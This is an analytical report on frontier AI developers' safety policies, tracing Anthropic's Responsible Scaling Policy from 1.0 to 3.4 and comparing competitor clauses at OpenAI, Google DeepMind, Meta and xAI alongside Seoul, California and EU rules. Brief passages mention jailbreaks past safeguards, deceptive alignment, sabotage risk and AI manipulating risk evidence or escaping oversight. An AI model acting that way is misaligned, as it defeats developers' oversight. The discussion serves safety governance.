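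A clause like this may make a promise to pause more believable, since rivals may doubt, perhaps rightly, that a company would stop even while a reckless competitor takes the lead. The clause also gave rivals a modest reason to be careful, because Anthropic's promise would still have applied if the competitor had equivalent safeguards.

Under every version of the policy from 1.0 to 2.2, Anthropic's board could also approve changes to it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, and the company had to publish them before they took effect. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical article from May 2025, pointed out that such policies were voluntary and that the United States had no binding rules for frontier AI. So although the 2023 promise did not depend on what ordinary competitors did, it lasted only as long as Anthropic's board kept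 it.

### Why Anthropic thought the promise would help

Anthropic (2026) later described four ways it had hoped the RSP would reduce risk. Its staff would treat safeguards as a launch requirement for models and finish them sooner. Other developers would adopt similar policies, in what Anthropic called a "race to the top", and these policies might become industry standards or laws. When a model reached a threshold, Anthropic would apply the safeguards itself and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Finally, it expected some later safeguards to be too difficult for one company, and hoped governments would by then see the danger and help coordinate them.

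The first two hopes also appear in the 2023 announcement, where Anthropic wrote that the system would push the company to solve safety problems to "unlock further scaling". Anthropic said less there about governments, beyond hoping to offer "useful inspiration to policymakers". It gave the fuller account in February 2026, while explaining why it had rewritten the policy, so that account is weaker evidence of what the company expected in 2023.

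On this theory, the promise could work even if Anthropic never paused, because the threat of a pause gave staff a reason to finish the safeguards on time. The theory was also a plan for escaping the collective action problem, with Anthropic acting alone at first and others then joining in. The competitor clause weakened the threat, because staff who fell behind might expect the company to lower the requirement if a careless rival was close to the same capabilities.

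In 2026, Anthropic judged that the first two hopes had partly come true. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. These rules are much weaker than a legal duty to pause. It is also unclear how much of this the RSP caused, since the British government was already urging developers to adopt such policies in 2023.

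### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

Anthropic revised the policy three times before it dropped the promise to pause alone in version 3.0, in February 2026.

| Version | In effect from | Main changes | Exception for rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version, with AI Safety Levels and the promise to pause | Extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe |
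| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Separate capability thresholds; less frequent testing; interim measures | Anthropic may lower safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New weapons threshold; AI research threshold split in two | Same as 2.0 |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security covers fewer insiders | Same as 2.0 |

In version 2.0, Anthropic stopped sorting models into levels and used "ASL" only for sets of safeguards. The safeguards a model needed now depended on whether it had certain abilities, which Anthropic called capability thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. The other was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, or to speed up AI progress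 dramatically. Anthropic no longer required ASL-3 safeguards for early signs of self-copying, which it had concluded were not dangerous enough at that level, and instead required only further testing and faster preparation.

Version 2.0 set a stricter burden of proof than the previous version, requiring Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold or else act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic also planned to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it was following its own procedures.

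But Anthropic also gave itself more alternatives to a pause. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures that offered the same level of protection. If those failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or delete it, though it thought this would rarely be necessary. It would not train another model of equal or greater ability until ASL-3 security was in place. As before, Anthropic could continue training if only the release safeguards were missing.

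Along with version 2.0, Anthropic reported four lapses from its first year under the policy:

- It finished its most recent evaluations three days late.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomy without updating the policy, as one reading of the text required.
- Some evaluations left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
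- In one area, it had not designed the evaluations to establish the sixfold safety margin.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. The delay hardly matters, but the last two lapses affect whether the promise to pause could work. A test that underestimates a model may give no warning, and the policy doesn't require a pause without one. Anthropic said it was now tracking the gaps in technique. It dealt with the other three problems mainly by changing the rules. It extended the testing interval from three months to six, clarified the wording about the tasks, and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates because it could not predict the margin reliably. The company had good reasons for these changes; for example, the short interval had led to rushed tests. But the changes also show how easily a company that writes its own rules can change them to match its practice.

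Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state build weapons of mass destruction. It also split the AI research threshold in two. A model that could replace an entry-level researcher would need ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. A model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress would need at least ASL-4 security, meaning protection against theft by states. Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration as two years' worth of growth in effective compute within one year. It put average growth from 2018 to 2024 at roughly 35-fold a year, so two years' worth would be about 1,000-fold.

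The company also dropped its promise to define each safety level before developing models at the level below, saying that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It still had to specify the safeguards for a threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. But Anthropic had not yet written the ASL-4 requirements, so nobody could tell whether it was on course to meet them in time.

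Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) narrowed the set of thieves that the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Previously, the only insiders it did not have to stop were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 added all other state-compromised insiders, and any employee who had lasting access to the systems that process model weights (a model's parameters) or could request temporary access. Those employees are the ones best placed to steal a model. Anthropic argued that they were few, and that its main worry about weapons was many people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen if someone found a way around the safeguards than if someone stole the model. That argument is plausible for the weapons threshold. But the change took effect in May 2025, the same month Anthropic first applied the standard, so a claim to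 have met the standard that month refers to the easier version.

### Claude Opus 4 and the third safety level

Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed below the weapons threshold but did somewhat better than its predecessors on tasks related to biological weapons. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic then decided to apply stronger safeguards to its next most advanced model, whether or not it had shown that they were necessary. Anthropic released that model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Some outside testers described it as qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold but could no longer rule it out, so the burden of proof in version 2.0 required ASL-3. Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

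Under the new safeguards, separate AI models checked what users typed and what Claude answered, and blocked a narrow range of harmful material, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic paid outside researchers to report universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards. To improve security, it limited how much data could leave its systems at once, which makes a large model harder to copy out, and required two people to authorise certain actions.

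Blocking harmful answers takes extra computing power and sometimes stops legitimate ones, and Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to occupy roughly 5 to 10% of its employees. In 2026 it nevertheless described this burden as reasonable and credited the RSP with pushing it to develop better methods for blocking dangerous content. Although this is Anthropic's own account, it is the best evidence that the policy worked inside the company, because it shows a threshold leading Anthropic to build safeguards before it was sure it needed them.

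The case did less to help Anthropic persuade others. By February 2026 the company could no longer argue strongly that the biological risk from its models was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. This uncertainty was a good reason to take precautions, but Anthropic acknowledged that it was a weak argument for asking the rest of the industry to do the same.

As far as public documents show, nothing triggered the pause clause. Anthropic's update log, which runs to May 2026, lists no pause in training under versions 1.0 to 2.2 and no use of the competitor clause. A short pause might not have become public, because the policy's disclosure rules mainly covered deployed models. The safeguards for Claude Opus 4 were ready at launch, so Anthropic never had to choose between its promise and keeping up with rivals. That choice was more likely to come at ASL-4, where Anthropic would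 have had to protect its models from states. It withdrew the promise before reaching that level.

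## 2023 to 2026: Other developers' policies and their clauses about competitors

Like Anthropic, OpenAI allowed itself an exception if rivals were careless. It added a competitor clause to its scaling policy in April 2025, six months after Anthropic added one. Google DeepMind considers rivals' models when it decides how well to protect its own. Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI have no clause about rivals, although one definition in Meta's first policy could have had a similar effect.

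### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its scaling policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Under that version, the company would release a model only if it rated the risk left after safeguards as medium or lower, and would continue developing a model only if that risk was high or lower.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, and in general OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger, so the safeguards must be in place while OpenAI is still developing it. OpenAI had not yet worked out the safeguards for Critical models, and it promised to "halt further development"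 of any such model until it had.

Version 2 also introduced an exception for rivals' conduct. If another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the rival did.
- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
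- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 clause, which applied even if a rival was only about to pass a threshold and did not require Anthropic to keep stronger safeguards than that rival. But OpenAI decides whether its own conditions are met, and the first would be hard to meet for a system that a rival has built but not released. In the announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI mentioned only systems that rivals release.

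Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected more broadly that the policy was not "much of a commitment" because OpenAI gave little indication of how certain it had to be that its safeguards worked. This vagueness also weakens the fourth condition, since a promise to be more protective than a rival means little without an agreed way to measure protection.

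Rivals can also affect OpenAI's safeguards even if OpenAI does not invoke the clause. Before a release, an internal committee judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. Among other things, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including how well other companies have guarded similar models. A careless release by another company could therefore lead the committee to judge weaker safeguards sufficient, and OpenAI has not said that the four conditions would apply in that case.

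OpenAI was still using the framework in August 2026, when it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in the upcoming model Astra.

### Google DeepMind's appeal to the whole industry

Google DeepMind (2024) published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, with capability thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. Version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025), published in February 2025, also addressed deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that conflict with its developer's. Version 3.0 followed in September 2025. Version 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2026) added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, and recommended stronger security against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

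In version 3.1, Google DeepMind describes the safety of frontier models as "a global public good". It warns that some protections lose much of their value unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". The clearest example is a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI. Google DeepMind recommends exceptional security for it, because a thief could use it to build far more powerful models, but stresses that the whole field must adopt this level of security.

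Google DeepMind also compares itself with rivals in individual decisions. When it assesses how people might misuse a model, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers have protected them. It may also accept weaker security than it recommends if other developers' security for similar models is no stronger. OpenAI's clause requires better safeguards than the rival's and a public acknowledgement, while Google DeepMind requires only equal security and does not promise to disclose that it relied on a comparison.

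Google DeepMind also does not promise to halt training at any threshold. It requires adequate security for further development of a model, but requires safeguards against misuse only before external release. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement but found its governance section thin and its external accountability limited.

### Meta's and xAI's changing promises

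Meta made the clearest promise to stop. In its first framework, from February 2025, Meta (2025) wrote that if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". But a model reached that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could lead to catastrophe, and Meta defined this to mean that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. If a rival had already released an equally capable model, Meta's would probably not have met this definition, so the promise might not have applied, even though the framework had no clause about competitors.

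In April 2026 Meta replaced this policy with version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and changed the action at the critical threshold from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Meta will now continue development only if it has reduced the catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The practical change is smaller than it appears, because the 2025 version already let Meta resume work once it had identified adequate safeguards. The new version also requires Meta to put those safeguards in place and validate them before continuing.

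Meta also made the threshold easier to reach. The main test is now whether a model would "substantially contribute to" a catastrophe, which it could do even if rivals offered something similar. The uniqueness test remains only for critical models whose risks Meta cannot mitigate in the planned release. In its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta called the new version "more rigorous". That is a fair description of how the policy treats rivals, but Meta also gave up an explicit promise to stop, which outsiders could have held it to.

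xAI loosened its conditions for releasing models during 2025. In a draft published in February, xAI (2025) considered safeguards adequate only if a model's test scores stayed within stated thresholds, but the thresholds were placeholders and the draft applied only to models not yet in development. The company promised an update within three months but took about six. In the August version, xAI (2025) dropped the threshold rule and planned to "balance various factors" when deciding on releases. It did set two numerical limits: a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure.

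xAI did not promise to stop development in any 2025 version of its policy. In the June 2026 version, xAI (2026) wrote that it would proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it judged the systemic risks acceptable. That comes close to a promise to stop, but xAI removed the numerical limits, so outsiders have less to check the commitment against.

| Policy | Limit on development | How rivals' conduct counts |
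|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Halt at Critical until it has specified safeguards | Can lower safeguards, on four conditions; also part of ordinary reviews |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Adequate security, but no promise to halt | Part of decisions on misuse and security |
| Meta, February 2025 | Stop if it cannot mitigate a critical risk | Indirectly, through the uniqueness test |
| Meta, April 2026 | Continue only if the risk is acceptable | Uniqueness test for some critical models only |
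| xAI, August 2025 | None | No clause |
| xAI, June 2026 | Continue only if the risk is acceptable | No clause |

### The marginal-risk argument

The competitor clauses rest on an argument about marginal risk, the extra danger that one more model creates. If a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere, an attacker whom one company refuses can go to another. Strict safeguards then burden the company and its honest users considerably but barely slow the attacker down. xAI applied the same reasoning to single answers in the 2025 versions of its policy, which allowed its models to respond to an otherwise restricted request if the information was easy to find online.

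An example shows where the argument works and where it fails. Suppose five firms have each built a model that attackers could use to cause a catastrophe. Attackers need only one model without safeguards, and having one available creates a 10% chance of catastrophe. If four firms release theirs without safeguards, the fifth adds no risk by doing the same. But once all five have done so, this is true of each firm, so by this measure none of them contributes any risk. Yet if all five added effective safeguards, the whole 10% would disappear.

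In other cases each release adds a little risk. If ten firms each release an unguarded model with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, although no firm adds more than two percentage points. If every firm considers two points too few to matter, all ten will release. OpenAI's second condition has this weakness if the company considers only the effect of its own change. A limit on total risk would avoid the problem, but no single firm controls it.

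The argument is therefore strongest when one model can replace another, as when a would-be attacker could get the same instructions from either. It is much weaker for loss of control, because each model that might escape human oversight is a separate danger. Google DeepMind's rules fit this distinction. They list rivals' models as a factor in releasing a model that people could misuse, but not in releasing one that might undermine human control or accelerate AI research.

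Whether the other model will stay available also matters. A competitor that runs a model on its own computers can later withdraw it or fix its safeguards, and the risk from competitors' models then falls again. Nobody can recall a model that the public has downloaded, such as the Brown University copy of GPT-2.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, limit the argument by measuring a model's abilities against a fixed baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds assume a world without generative AI. A rival's release can still reduce the protection that each company requires.

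### How one clause can set off another

If several companies have competitor clauses, one that lowers its standards in response to a careless rival may give another a reason to do the same. How far standards can fall depends on the clauses' wording. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, and firms A and B are at 8 when firm C releases a similar model at 3.

A and B can fall to 4 if they must stay above the careless rival, as under OpenAI's clause, or to 3 if they only have to match it. If the clause sets no minimum, as in Anthropic's 2024 version, A could go to 2, and B and C could then cite A as a reason to go even lower. OpenAI's wording prevents this, because two firms that must each stay above the other can't keep going lower in response to each other.

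That protection depends on accurate measurement. If A overrates its safeguards by two points, it can believe it is at 4 when it is at 2, and B may respond to the true figure. OpenAI's clause also does not specify when the company would restore its old requirements if the rival improved, so standards could fall faster than they recover.

There is some evidence that developers' promises have weakened together, but little evidence that the clauses about competitors caused it. In early 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone and added an appendix on competitors, and about two months later Meta removed the word "Stop" from its policy. But Meta did not mention rivals in its change log, and it tightened its threshold at the same time. At the end of June, xAI adopted its first condition on development.

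### The Seoul commitments

Governments had already tried to get companies to accept a common minimum. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish their policies by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Google DeepMind described the commitments as an important step in a collective effort when it announced version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025.

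The companies jointly promised restraint, with no exception that applied if rivals were careless. But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody had the power to enforce the promise.

Not all twenty signatories published a policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with published policies when Anthropic's was at version 2.2, between May 2025 and February 2026, so at least eight signatories had none. Some of those that did publish followed the Seoul promise only in part. OpenAI's clause on halting at Critical and Meta's original promise to stop come closest to it. Google DeepMind has no explicit equivalent for development, and xAI had none until June 2026, two years after Seoul.

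Policy texts are also an imperfect guide to overall safety. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after removing its promise to stop. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, although its new policy took effect on 30 June and may have come too late to count. Mistral, a French signatory, came last.

### What California and the European Union require

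California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, turned part of the Seoul promise into law. The largest frontier developers must publish a policy on catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

The law covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's framework does. Its definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. xAI (2025) quoted this definition in a version of its policy updated two days before the law took effect. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. It kept the Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach, including practices that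 go beyond what the law requires.

SB 53's main effect on competitor clauses is that a company can't quietly ignore its published policy when a rival pulls ahead. The company can still weaken the policy or use an exception already in it. Three months after the law took effect, Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" in its policy. Meta described the new rule in a public log but did not explain there why it preferred it.

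The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but companies that sign can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must have a safety framework with criteria for acceptable risk, and may go ahead with a model only if its risks meet those criteria. The condition in xAI's June 2026 policy closely follows the code's wording. Signatories must also explain changes to their frameworks and send the updated versions to the EU's AI Office.

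A signatory can loosen its own criteria, because the code lets each company define what is acceptable. But the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks applies whatever the company's policy permits, and the European Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw a model. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that legislation uses companies' policies as a source and point of reference, so if many companies weaken theirs, the legal standard may weaken too.

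## February to July 2026: Anthropic drops the promise to pause alone

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its scaling policy with a comprehensive rewrite that dropped the general promise to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) commits the company to some rules whatever its rivals do and recommends stricter ones for the whole industry. The company promises to delay its own models only in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals.

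The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic deals with laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents. Its focus has shifted from catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths in version 1.0 to the most severe harms in version 3.0, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

### What Anthropic asks of the industry and of itself

Anthropic set out the division in a table that lists, for each of four capability thresholds, its own plans and what it thinks every frontier developer should do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. The two lists differ most for automated research. This threshold covers AI that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests for this ability only in AI research. In version 3.0, a model crosses the threshold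 if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument for three claims:

- Nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it.
- Malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive, can't get significant help from it either.
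- The model has no dangerous goals, or is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own.

The first claim would probably require security at about level 4 on the five-level scale of the research organisation RAND, which means protection against theft by states. The third claim is hard to establish because AI systems might by then do much of the research behind the risk assessment. Anthropic therefore wants developers to consider whether an AI has manipulated the evidence.

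Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold lists projects to complete, whereas the industry list describes a level of safety to reach. Anthropic will research unconventional ways to secure its models, keep records of all critical development work and have AI search them for problems, and test Claude's behaviour systematically. It will also try to find more weaknesses in its safeguards than the outside researchers it pays to look for them, and publish the results for outside review. Anthropic could finish every project and still be unable to argue that its models are safe from theft by a hostile state. It acknowledges that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

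The gap between what Anthropic promises to do itself and what it recommends for the industry is wider for more dangerous models. If a model can help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 protections, and expects that to satisfy its recommendation for the industry. If a model can help expert teams develop new weapons, Anthropic promises only to apply safeguards of that strength to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers, although it thinks the industry would probably need level 4 security.

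Anthropic wants outside bodies to decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. It admits that without these bodies, developers may have very different ideas of what is good enough. Its recommendations are therefore closer to a proposal for regulation than to a standard companies could apply by themselves.

### Roadmaps, Risk Reports and outside review

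The old policy put pressure on Anthropic's staff by making safeguards a condition of training and release. Version 3.0 relies more on public disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards and policy, and report whether it meets them. The goals are not binding and the company can change them, but it says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it can't reach it.

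Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argued that a realistic goal can motivate people more than an impossible one, just as a runner may go faster chasing a personal record than a world record. In his experience, the old policy worked mainly because everyone at Anthropic knew that its leaders had publicly backed a goal and that missing it would be embarrassing. He conceded that embarrassment is a weaker incentive than having to stop training.

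Anthropic has met several of its goals so far. By 2 April, it had launched its planned security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. In October it completed a harder goal, three months early. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards and compared the system with the bounties it had paid outside researchers between April and September. Meeting the first two goals is weak evidence that models are safer, because launching projects and writing a report are only preparation. The third is better evidence, although Anthropic made the comparison itself.

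Later in October, Anthropic also added a goal that concerns restraint more directly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the company planned to produce a policy framework on how quickly AI development should proceed. The plan does not commit Anthropic to slowing down.

The second new document, the Risk Report, comes out every three to six months. It covers all the models Anthropic has released and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks, including any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. In each report, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify the risks. It must also say whether its models have crossed any thresholds and whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally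 make the final decision.

The marginal-risk argument now also belongs in the Risk Report. Anthropic may judge that the total danger from the industry's AI systems is high and still go ahead, partly because its own models add little to it. It must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Under version 2.2, a careless rival could justify an exception to the required safeguards. Version 3.0 usually sets no requirement that would need an exception, so the comparison with rivals becomes part of an ordinary decision.

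Anthropic must commission an outside review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need to assess the overall risk. In practice, a highly capable model is one that has crossed the automated research threshold. Reviewers would see an almost complete version of the report and publish their comments, including any criticism of Anthropic. They could not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. In February, Anthropic said its models did not yet require such a review, but that it was already running pilots.

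Karnofsky defended the late start of external review, arguing that a reviewer who has seen confidential evidence has great credibility and that Anthropic could not easily answer an unfair review without revealing secrets. He also said impartial reviewers are hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and might donate to the nonprofits best qualified for the work. But he thought the threshold should ideally be somewhat lower, and said it was set so high partly because of a lack of time. Until a model reaches the threshold, readers of a Risk Report may have only Anthropic's own account.

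### What Anthropic still promises if rivals are behind or careful

In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic makes two conditional commitments to delay. Both apply only to highly capable models, so a model that could help create a new biological weapon triggers neither commitment unless it also crosses the automated research threshold.

The first promise applies when Anthropic has built such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

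The second applies when other developers have highly capable models, or soon will, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of these competitors can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can.

Anthropic's third promise is to make a significant effort to match any significantly better safeguard that a competitor adopts, if Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic does not promise to delay anything in the meantime.

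The table applies these rules to a case in which Anthropic has a highly capable model but can't yet show that it is safe.

| Rivals with a similar model now or soon | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| None, on clear evidence | To delay until it has a strong safety argument or loses its lead |
| At least one, all with strong safeguards, on strong evidence | To delay until its own protection is as good |
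| At least one with weak safeguards | No delay |
| Anthropic can't tell | No delay |

Anthropic decides which row applies. It expects that in many cases it won't have enough information and will have to use its "best judgment". The policy doesn't specify what counts as a significant lead or as "soon", and it gives no outsider a role in deciding. The Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear.

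The last row is a large change from version 2.2, in which the promise applied unless Anthropic found that a rival was careless. In version 3.0, Anthropic has to hold back only if it has good evidence about its rivals. This change may decide many real cases, because rivals' safeguards are hard to observe and their unreleased models are even harder.

Karnofsky made the change because, he argued, a promise to pause whenever Anthropic lacked evidence about competitors might force it into a very costly pause that nobody thought was good for the company or the world. He described the appendix as a signal of intentions, not a strong solution to a coordination problem, and expected its benefits and drawbacks to be fairly small.

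The first promise applies when no rival is close behind, which is when a pause is likely to achieve the most and harm the company the least. But if rivals keep working during the pause, the lead shrinks, so a company a year ahead can pause for less than a year before the promise lapses.

The second promise suits an assurance game, but Anthropic wants strong evidence about every relevant rival, which presumably means confidence well above the 51% or so that was enough in the two-lab example. Suppose each rival independently has an 80% chance of convincing Anthropic that its safeguards are strong. The condition then holds 80% of the time with one rival, but only about 33% of the time with five (0.8⁵). The drop would be smaller if rivals' standards rise and fall together, as they probably do. Even so, one careless rival can release Anthropic from its promise, so a careful company can't secure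 Anthropic's restraint by improving only its own safeguards.

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's main reason was what it called "a collective action problem". The total risk depends on every developer, so one company's safeguards can't keep it low. In the policy's introduction, Anthropic wrote that one company pausing while others continued without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe". It argued that the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and promote the public benefit. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

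With the competitor clause of 2024, Anthropic had argued that its own models would add little to the risk if a rival was already careless. It now went further and argued that a pause could increase the risk. That argument depends heavily on Anthropic's belief that it is more careful than its rivals and that they could not replace its influence or research.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME he didn't think it made sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported.

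Anthropic gave two further reasons when it announced the rewrite. It said its ambiguous evidence had done little to persuade governments, which had come to prioritize competitiveness and economic growth. It also doubted that one company could build the safeguards that later thresholds would require. Its example was RAND's security level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable attackers in their highest-priority operations. RAND had called that level "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

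That example only partly supports Anthropic's point, because level 5 is stricter than the level 4 security that Anthropic now recommends to the industry for automated research. Karnofsky's argument about timing was stronger. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect models from state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. If he was right, the old promise would soon have forced Anthropic to choose between a very long pause and invoking its competitor clause.

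Anthropic could have avoided that choice by defining the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected this option because easy definitions would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Karnofsky gave another reason, which does not appear in Anthropic's announcement. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, the policy would have required a pause or slowdown, which could have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that safeguards were on track. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he expected risk assessments to be more honest if their consequences were less severe.

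On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first of its two AI research thresholds, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. But it said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Crossing the threshold would have required a written safety case, though not necessarily a pause. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. The episode supports Karnofsky's point that such lines were hard to apply, though the timing does not show that Anthropic had misjudged the model.

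The incentive problem is a serious argument against promises like the one in the old policy. A company that would lose a lot by finding danger has a reason not to find it, and outsiders can't easily check its conclusions. One solution is to reduce that loss. Another is to have someone outside the company judge the danger, which version 3.0 only begins to do.

Karnofsky also disputed that the policy had ever been meant to produce a pause. He had helped METR develop the general idea in 2023, and he said a substantial voluntary pause was not one of its main goals. But he joined Anthropic full-time only in January 2025, and in 2023 Anthropic had called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of its policy. He accepted that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself to pause alone, and wrote that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

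He still thought that pausing alone could be the right decision in some future circumstances, but he did not want to promise it because he couldn't specify those circumstances in advance. They would depend on the political situation and on how convincing the evidence of danger was. He expected that a pause in early 2026 would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit.

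Karnofsky denied that those conditions were a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma also does best by racing while the other holds back. His objection makes more sense if he thinks these companies would not prefer joint restraint to a race, because then no outcome would be better than a race for all the players. That view is more pessimistic than Anthropic's phrase "collective action problem" suggests.

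### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in less than five months. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Most of the edits concern procedure, but two affect when the company might hold back.

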